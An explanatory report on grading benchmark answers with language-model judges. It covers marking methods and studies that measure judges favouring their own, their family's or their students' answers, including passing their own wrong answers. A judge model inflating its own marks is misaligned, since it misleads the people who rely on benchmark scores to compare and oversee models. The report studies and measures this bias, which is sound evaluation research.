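# Grading benchmark answers with a separate model judge and human graders

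## What are the roles in a benchmark graded by a separate model and by people?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, which a simple program can grade. Many others ask for free-form answers, such as an explanation, a plan or a name given within a sentence. A reader has to decide whether each of these answers is right, or how good it is. People used to do this, but large language models, the same kind of system that writes the answers, now do much of it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, attributes the change to the expense and slowness of human grading and the growing volume of evaluations.

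The *answering model* is the model under test. The *judge* is a language model that marks its answers, also called an "autograder", "autorater" or "LLM-as-a-judge". A *human grader* is a person who marks the same answers under the same instructions as the judge, but usually only a small sample of them. The judge and the answering model may be the same model or closely related, in which case the judge's marks may favour the answering model. Evaluators try to guard against this by choosing an unrelated judge and by comparing its marks with those of human graders.

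### One answer on its way to a score

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the second phase of two Brazilian universities' entrance exams, in which candidates write out their answers. The paper's worked example is a question about the role of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in muscle contraction. According to the official answer, ATP supplies the energy that separates the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin.

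Before any test began, a language model named Sabiá-4 split each official answer into separate criteria. The ATP question has three: the answer states that ATP provides energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. The answering model then gets the question and writes its reply. In the example, it describes ATP as a source of energy and names both proteins, but leaves out the cross-bridges.

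The judge, again Sabiá-4, receives the question, the reply and the three criteria. It receives the official answer only indirectly, through the criteria. For each criterion it returns "met" or "not met" and cites the passage that supports the verdict. A reply that meets two of the three criteria gets 2/3 × 10 = 6.67 points. The answering model's benchmark score is its average over all 880 subquestions. With 21 models tested, the judge had 18,480 replies to mark.

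Two human reviewers applied the same criteria to five models' replies on 11 subquestions, a total of 55 replies, or about 0.3 percent of all replies. Their marks were used to check the judge and did not count toward the score. Such a check is more useful if the human graders work blind. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert graded with the judges' rubric without seeing the judges' marks.

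A single wrong mark barely changes a model's average. If the judge had overlooked the missing cross-bridges, the reply would have earned 10 points, and the model's average would have risen by less than 0.004. Repeated errors in one direction could change the ranking. If the judge made that mistake for one model on every tenth subquestion, the model would gain a third of a point, more than the 0.27 points that separated the first model from the fifth in the ranking Santos and colleagues published.

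### Why a program cannot just compare the words

The cheap alternative to a judge is exact string matching, in which a program passes an answer only if it matches the stored answer character for character. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, illustrates the problem with "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which mean the same thing but don't match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives another example, in which the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" but the model may write "the FBI" or "F.B.I.".

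Looser rules fix some of this. A program can ignore capitals and punctuation, accept listed abbreviations, or look for the stored words anywhere in the reply. But if the stored answer is "FBI", searching the whole reply also passes "it was the CIA, not the FBI", so looser rules fail fewer correct answers but pass more wrong ones. No rule about wording could have given the ATP reply its score of two thirds.

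Some benchmarks combine exact matching with a model judge. *VisualNeedle* (2026), which tests whether models can find small details in crowded images, first tidies up the text and checks for an exact match. It then sends only the answers that don't match to the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A judge can have trouble with wording too. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised benchmark of short factual questions, the researchers had a judge grade each answer ten times at a higher randomness setting to find answers it graded inconsistently. Approximate answers to numeric questions were among the patterns that caused problems.

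### Four ways of marking

The methods differ in what the judge has in front of it and in what it gives back.

| Way of marking | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Against a reference answer | The question, the reference answer and the model's answer | Correct or incorrect, sometimes also "not attempted" |
| By rubric | The question, the answer and a list of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer | Met or not met, for each criterion |
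| By numeric score | The question, the answer and a description of the scale | A number, for example from 1 to 10 |
| By pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | The better answer, or a tie |

A *reference answer* is one that people know or agree to be right. The best-known template for grading against a reference answer comes from SimpleQA, the original benchmark of short factual questions, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints the template's examples. In one, the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama", and the judge should accept "sasha and malia obama" because only the meaning counts. The judge should also accept a hedged reply if it contains the whole reference and nothing that contradicts it. Numerical answers must be correct to the last significant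 figure of the reference.

Marking against a reference answer is only as good as the reference. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with a reference inherits its gaps, but a judge without one tends to pass wrong answers. The reference doesn't always come from a person. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

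A *rubric* breaks the decision into smaller ones. The ATP criteria all count equally, but a rubric can also weight its criteria. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on language teaching, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria worth 10 and 5 points and one fault worth −5. An answer that meets the first criterion and commits the fault scores (10 − 5)/15, or one third. The judge and the human graders also get a reference answer for guidance.

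When a judge gives a *numeric score*, it decides for itself how much each fault matters. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), the judge receives a user's request, the reply and a checklist, writes an analysis of each item, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. No rule sets how many points to deduct for a given fault, so two judges can see the same faults and still give different scores. Short scales with a description of each score leave less room for such differences. *SecRespond* uses 0 to 3 for detecting an attack and 0 to 2 for planning the response. Some authors also call these descriptions a rubric, so a paper that mentions "rubric-based" marking without details may mean this kind of scale.

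In *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Commey notes that people often agree more with one another in this format than when they assign absolute scores. The order of the two answers can sway the judge, so Krumdick and colleagues run every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie if the choice changes. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses three passes with rotated positions and takes the majority choice. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a trial of an AI dental hygiene coach, avoids the problem because its judge marks each answer in a separate prompt.

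The choice of method probably also affects how much room a judge has for favouritism. A judge checking whether a reply names actin and myosin has little discretion, but one choosing the better of two replies has a great deal, and it may be comparing its own writing directly with a competitor's.

### Three ties between judge and answer

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is the judge, it may have to mark answers that it wrote itself. It shows *self-preference* if it marks them more favourably than equally good answers by others. High marks alone don't show self-preference, because a strong model's answers may deserve them. In a medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge favoured its own model's answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest.

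GPT-4o may also have to grade answers by another OpenAI model. If it favours them, that is called *family preference*. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of AI agents that maintain documentation, counts two models as one family when they come from the same developer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does so when they share a basic design and much of their training text. The two definitions mostly cover the same models. *Play Favorites* (2025) measures family preference separately from self-preference, and a benchmark can be open to both. In *K-Bench* (2026), for example, which collects requests that scientists make of AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own work and that of GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer.

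The remaining connection between a judge and the model it grades is through training data. Developers often train a model, called a *student model*, on text that another model generated. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write thousands of answers, trained a small model from the company Mistral on them, and then had GPT-4o judge that student. The student may have picked up GPT-4o's style, format and wording, and GPT-4o may reward them, even though it did not write the student's answers and OpenAI did not build the student. The resulting inflation of marks is called *preference leakage*.

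Their definition involves a data generator G, a student S that learns from G's text, and a judge J. Leakage occurs when J is related to G and gives S's answers a higher average mark than an unrelated judge J′ of equal ability would:

average mark from J > average mark from J′

J and G are related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family, or if one was made by training the other further or by training on the other's output. The comparison is hard to carry out because two equally able judges can differ in strictness, and an experiment has to separate that difference from favouritism.

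An outsider can spot the first tie from a model's name and the second from its developer's name. Neither name reveals a tie through training data, and Li and colleagues point out that most developers do not disclose what they train on. Two models can have both a family tie and a data tie, as when a company trains a small model on the output of its large one.

Papers on benchmarks often group all of this under the name "preference leakage". *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, cites Li and colleagues for the finding that a judge inflates scores when it shares a model, lineage or vendor with "the generator". That summary omits the student model, so a reader will take it to cover a judge that marks its own answers or a sibling model's. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* uses the phrase for an unrelated problem, in which a user's personal preferences appear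 in replies where they do not belong. From here on, this report uses "preference leakage" only in the strict sense of a judge inflating the scores of a student model that learned from text by that judge or a related model.

### The usual advice

A common recommendation is to take the judge from another model family. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on testing models for particular applications, recommends this for any comparison between vendors. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving a whole family for judging and using it in none of the systems under test. They prefer a *panel* of several judges that vote, excluding the vote of any judge that shares lineage with the system being graded. They also warn that reserving a family may not remove the bias, since models from different developers learn from overlapping text.

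The other recommendation is to check the judge against marks given by people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, recommends doing this on a representative sample. Bavaresco (2025) recommends doing it on the specific task before using the judge.

Benchmarks follow this advice unevenly. *Mind the Gap* follows the first part strictly. Three judges from three model families, all different from the answering model's, decide by majority, and a fourth judge from the answering model's own family is excluded from all headline figures. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a benchmark on South Asian memes, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its main judge although other Gemini models are among those tested. A judge from another vendor, Qwen3-32B, therefore marked everything again, and people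 rated 100 memes per language. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a user's preferences over long conversations, uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its main judge. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked 2,000 sampled items that excluded its own answers, and human judges marked 100 using the main judge's exact rubric.

BLUEX v2 departs furthest from the first recommendation. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, applied them, and was one of the 21 models under test. Santos and colleagues list this as a threat to validity. They say they chose Sabiá-4 because it is strong in Portuguese and because its developer, Maritaca AI, supplied the credits to run it. They rely on the official answers behind the criteria and on their two human reviewers to keep the marks fair.

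hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model* (2025), a guide for people who build AI applications, says that using the same model to write answers and to judge them is usually fine, because a narrow pass-or-fail decision is a different task from writing the answer, and what matters is whether the judge matches human labels. The guide recommends checking for a high rate of agreement on good answers and on bad ones separately, using a labelled set that the developer has held back. That check is sensible for an application with one model, but a benchmark compares many, and a judge can match people well over the whole set while scoring the one model it is related to too high.

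## How strongly do models favour their own answers when they judge?

A model's raw win rate when it judges its own answers depends on both the quality of those answers and how the model treats them as a judge. In the medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 percent of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, placed its own answer above only 18.8 percent of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

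To separate the two, researchers need a measure of each answer's quality that doesn't depend on the judge. Four studies took that measure from different sources, and their main figures look hard to reconcile. In one, a strong model preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86 percent of the time. In another, about nine tenths of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments disappeared once the researchers accounted for how the same judges treated other models' wrong answers.

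### Choosing a wrong answer over a right one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), and short programming tasks with tests (MBPP+). Their eleven judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders, could call a tie, and gave its verdict as a single letter without writing out any reasoning first.

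The researchers then looked at the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two rates:

legitimate self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own answer and that answer was correct ÷ all cases where the judge chose its own answer

harmful self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own answer although it was wrong ÷ all cases where its own answer was wrong

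Both rates can be high at once because they have different denominators. Suppose a strong judge has the correct answer in 190 of 200 such comparisons. It chooses its own answer in 185 of those 190, and also in 8 of the 10 where its opponent was right. Its legitimate self-preference is 185 of the 193 times it chose its own answer, or 96 percent. Its harmful self-preference is 8 of the 10 times its opponent was right, or 80 percent.

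Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, comes close to this profile on MATH500, where it preferred its own answer in 55 percent of all comparisons. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97 percent of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. These two figures were 84 and 73 percent on MMLU, and 85 and 63 percent on the programming tasks. Across the eleven judges, models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly justified. On the mathematics and knowledge questions, they were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

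The 86 percent figure is less reliable than it appears. It is the unweighted average of seven rates, one for each opponent: 100 percent against five of them, 53 percent against GPT-4o and 50 percent against Mistral-Small. A strong model seldom fails a problem that a weak one solves, so the 100 percent rates are based on few cases. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and had only 20 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-72B to analyse.

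A judge that could not solve a problem is badly placed to recognise the solution. If Qwen2.5-72B made an algebra mistake while answering, it may well make the same mistake while judging and accept the wrong answer, whoever wrote it. A harmful rate of 86 percent could therefore come from weak mathematics as easily as from favouritism. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers.

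### The judge's errors about other models

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made that comparison with rubrics. Twelve models from five families answered the same tasks, and each then marked everyone's answers, criterion by criterion, as met or not met. For each pairing of judge and answering model, the researchers took the criteria that the answers had really failed and counted the share that the judge marked as met. This share is the judge's *false-positive rate* for that model. They then divided one rate by another:

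self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers

A judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out the judge's own family because the judge may also favour related models.

The effect was small on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47. It wrongly passed itself on 7 of the 32 criteria it had failed, or 22 percent, compared with 15 percent for unrelated models. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.5 to 2.5.

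The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Pombal and colleagues turned each of 5,685 software tests into a criterion, and the judge decided whether the program would pass it. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, which is hard to interpret without the rates used to calculate it.

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
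| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of the tests their own programs failed. The ratio of this share to the share for other models' programs is twelve times as high for GPT-5 only because it made so few mistakes about those programs.

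A model can also have a high ratio but gain few points, and the points matter more for a benchmark. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them. If it had passed its own failures only as often as it passed unrelated models' failures, its score for itself would have been about 2 points lower. The same calculation gives about 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.34, because its programs failed over 2,000 tests, so it had far more failures that it could wrongly pass.

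GPT-5's ratio might also arise because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are subtle, and any judge might miss them. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Even on the same tests, though, the faults in the other programs may have been easier to see.

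HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, has criteria that no program can check, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family. A "false positive" here means only that the judge passed something that most of those models failed. Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1. The two Llama 4 models were clearly harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54, from rates of 8.3 and 5.4 percent. The vote included GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, which may share some of GPT-5's preferences. Leaving OpenAI's models out of the vote raised GPT-5's ratio to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Leaving out Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed the Llama ratios.

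On HealthBench, after allowing for each judge's general strictness, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself the most, by almost 11 points on a scale of 100. It was the smallest Google model in the test. Not all of that is self-preference, since six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by only 4.6 points, but that is harder to explain by other causes. Of the other eleven judges, only the two Claude models scored GPT-5 above the reference, and by less than 2 points. Five judges scored themselves slightly too low.

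Pombal and colleagues also had the open models mark the same IFEval answers by rubric, by overall score and by pairwise comparison. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than under the other two methods, where it was about equal. Chen and colleagues' figures all come from pairwise comparisons, so they probably lie toward the upper end of the self-preference a judge would show under a rubric.

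### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

The self-preference ratio still mostly compares mistakes on different tasks. Roytburg and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the author of the mistake. They started from a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Next they took out the judge's answer and put in one by a third model that had also lost to the same opponent's answer. They recorded the probability that the judge voted for this substitute, and subtracted:

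excess self-preference = probability of a vote for the judge's own losing answer − probability of a vote for another model's losing answer

If a question is too hard for a judge, the judge may often vote for each of the losing answers, but the difference between the two rates will be close to zero. If several substitutes were available, the researchers averaged over them.

Roytburg and colleagues found that on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54 percent and other models' wrong answers 34 percent, a difference of 20 points. The 54 percent is lower than the 86 percent in the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, at least partly because the two studies used different methods. Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts and gave each opponent equal weight, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities and pooled all the cases.

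They applied this substitute-answer baseline to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. The baseline often accounted for all of the apparent self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong mathematics answers 31 percent of the time, but for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49 percent chance and other models' inferior summaries about 67 percent. In other cases, models favoured their own answers well beyond what the baseline predicted, for example by 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. This excess was statistically significant in about half of the experiments.

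The paper reports how much measured self-preference fell in each experiment once the researchers subtracted the baseline. The average fall, excluding the four experiments on news summaries, is 89.6 percent, so about a tenth remained. The introduction agrees with this, attributing an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. But the abstract says the results that remain significant cover 89.6 percent of "total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the bias survived.

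That average covers very different judges. In 16 of those 50 experiments the substitute did better than the judge's own answer, which counts as a fall of more than 100 percent and pulls the average up. Capping those falls at 100 percent lowers the average to about 85 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B the fall was between 60 and 69 percent on the three tasks with checkable answers, so 31 to 40 percent of its measured self-preference remained. Larger models generally kept more of it than small ones, which agrees with the trend Chen and colleagues reported.

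The method depends on the substitute being a fair replacement. Suppose a judge wrongly calculates that the answer is 12, and its own earlier answer was also 12. If the substitute is 15, the judge has a reason to reject it regardless of which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 13 points to 8, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4 to 13. So the baseline does seem to remove most of the measured bias, but the exact amount left for any one model looks unreliable.

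A judge that passes wrong answers to hard questions makes all the benchmark scores too high, even if it is equally lenient to every model. But equal leniency gives no model an advantage over another that fails the same questions. Only the extra leniency a judge shows its own answers moves it above equally accurate models in the ranking.

### One answer, eight judges

Most benchmarks that need a judge have no answer key, which rules out these methods unless other models supply the verdicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids the need for a key by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had submitted to an online service. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, all from recent generations. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to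 worst, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

rank advantage = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Giving good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's number, because the outside judges also rank good answers high.

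All eight models had a positive rank advantage, with an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

| Model | Rank advantage for its own answers | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
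| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them 4.7, in the lower half of the list. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 1.04 on average, while the others ranked them 2.0. Its advantage of 0.97 places is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it is almost the largest possible, because a model that the other judges already rank second on average can gain only one place.

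Effects of this size can change which model wins. Across all eight judges, Opus came first by a wide margin and GPT-5.6 Terra came second. If Terra had been the only judge, it would have won. It gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44, and because answers could not tie, no other model's average could have been better than 1.56.

A small part of the 1.22 places comes from ranking the answers against each other. A judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes the other seven down on average, so each answer ranks slightly lower with outside judges than it would if they didn't favour their own. If the judges agreed on everything except their own answers, this would account for about 0.15 places.

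The judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and the results differed from the rankings. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them far higher. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the outside judges did, yet still ranked them near the bottom. Scores depend on how strict a judge is in general, and a strict judge can mark itself down while marking its competitors down further. The researchers made ranks the main measure because a judge's general strictness doesn't affect them.

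The judges' preference for their own answers did not depend on the scoring criteria. When they ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the average advantage was 1.26 places. The advantage was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in a second task where the models acted as doctors in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. It showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

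Whether this is favouritism depends on the definition. If training had given GPT-5.6 Sol a strong preference for answers that list every exception and name a guideline, it would write such answers and also rank them high, including its own. A doctor who believes in short, firm advice would likewise favour colleagues' notes written that way, without wishing to promote their own. A consistent preference for one style produces a positive rank advantage, and the study design can't distinguish it from a preference for the model's own work as such. The researchers prefer the term "affinity" for a model's own output because the judges did not know who had written each answer.

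This report defines self-preference as any taste that lifts a model's answers above equally good answers by others, whatever its cause. The study doesn't establish that the answers were equally good. Its standard is the average opinion of seven other models, each of which also favours its own answers. The results include no human rankings because the planned review, in which physicians would not see which model wrote each answer, was still incomplete. If the physicians agreed with Sol, its advantage of 2.94 places would be a sign that it judged better than the other seven models.

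Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not include its answers. Across 20 models, more capable models did not generally show less self-preference. To check the automatic labels, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the labels for 79.8 percent of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. In the remaining fifth, a judge that preferred its own answer may have been right.

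### Where the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. For example, four figures for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 differ widely, even though the judge and the problems are the same.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it prefer its own answer? | 55% | Chen and colleagues |
| When it prefers its own answer and only one is correct, how often is its own the correct one? | 97% | Chen and colleagues |
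| When its own answer is wrong and the other is correct, how often does it prefer its own? | 86% | Chen and colleagues |
| How much more likely is it to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's? | 20 points | Roytburg and colleagues |

All four can be true. The last is closest to self-preference as benchmark users should understand it, because only it compares the judge's own wrong answers with equally wrong answers by others. Chen and colleagues read the 86 percent as a bias toward the judge's own work, but the later study shows that at least half of it is probably a failure to recognise wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

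The results for GPT-5 conflict with those of Roytburg and colleagues. For the typical judge they tested, switching from its own mistakes to another model's removed about 90 percent of the measured bias. A similar switch, on LiveCodeBench tests that both programs had failed, removes between 8 and 18 percent of GPT-5's bias, going by the ratios of Pombal and colleagues. The difference in method does not obviously explain the conflict, because rubrics tend to reduce self-preference. The difference in judges is a likelier reason. Roytburg and colleagues worked mainly with open models of up to 72 billion parameters and with older OpenAI models such as GPT-4, and even there the larger models kept more of their bias. OpenAI's newer models also had the largest rank advantages in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where the judges from other developers showed advantages of between 0.3 and 1.2 places.

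Other models show the opposite pattern. Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own programs on LiveCodeBench but graded its own answers more strictly on HealthBench, so a result from one benchmark may not hold on another, even for the same judge.

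## Why does a model favour its own answers?

Evaluators normally give the judge answers without names, so any favouritism must be a response to the text itself. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is self-recognition, where the judge detects that it wrote an answer and gives it a higher mark for that reason. The second is familiarity, where the judge favours text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable. The third is shared mistakes, where the judge repeats a mistake it made when answering the question and so accepts the wrong answer.

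The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If recognition is the cause, a judge that gets better at spotting its own text should also favour it more. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should rate another model's text as highly as its own when both are equally predictable. If shared mistakes are the cause, the judge should accept another model's wrong answer as readily as its own when both contain the same mistake.

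### Recognising its own text

The idea that judges recognise their own writing goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries by people. They showed a model two summaries of the same article, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one test they asked which summary was better, and in another which one the model had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence, because the order alone often changed the choice. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent and Llama 2 89 percent.

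GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also beat chance overall, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from those by people, not from those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Recognition was harder without a second summary to compare. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it rarely answered yes, even when it had.

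To test whether recognition and preference are connected, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on the recognition task, using summaries of 500 articles. Both then recognised their own summaries more than 90 percent of the time. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions of the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The recognition and preference scores of these versions fell on the same line. The researchers count this in favour of their hypothesis, because the link holds however a model was trained. But counting vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship, so if its two scores still move together, something else may be affecting both. It could be confidence, since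 both scores are averages of the model's confidence, and the recognition training made the models' choices more confident.

In another experiment, which needed no training, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two labels swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which chose the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference to their choices on CNN/DailyMail, or to Llama 2's on either collection.

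Panickssery and colleagues call these results initial evidence and do not claim that recognition causes the preference. They ruled out one alternative, that recognition training had taught the models to write better summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. But control tasks can exclude only the causes that someone thinks to test, and the researchers say that proof would require tools for examining a model's inner workings that did not yet exist. Some causes are also hard to separate from recognition. If a model recognises its own writing by its wordiness, training it to notice length will raise both its recognition and self-preference scores, but length is then part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation.

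The study also had no independent measure of which summary was better. When Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 as that measure and applied their baseline, GPT-4's apparent self-preference disappeared. The experiment that led to the recognition hypothesis may therefore have involved little favouritism.

### Preferring predictable text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing a likely one. The same probabilities show how surprising the model finds a text by someone else. *Perplexity* condenses them into one number:

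perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, p₂ the second, and so on for all n words. (Models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Suppose a judge gives the three words of a short answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If another model words the same answer differently and the judge gives those words probabilities of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20, the perplexity is 10. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it built them from words to which it gave high probabilities.

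In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether judges favour replies with low perplexity, meaning replies that are more predictable to the judge. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared two models' replies to the same question and voted for the better one. For each pair, they calculated how much more predictable one reply was to the judge than the other, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose it. People may also prefer predictable replies, since fluent text is often good, so only the difference between the judge and people counts as bias. Of the six open models they tested this way, four favoured predictable replies more than people did.

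They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. For four of the six models (all but Dolly and StableLM), authorship made little difference once the gap in perplexity was the same. A predictable reply by another model did about as well as one by the judge. The researchers conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models measured. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other one. But the researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they could not test whether predictability explained its self-preference. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also relied on predictability more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own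 replies.

OpenAssistant's 12-billion-parameter open model also fits the theory badly. It favoured predictable replies more than people did, and its own replies were more predictable to it than others' were. It should have overrated its own replies, but it slightly underrated them, so predictability can affect a judge's marks without producing self-preference.

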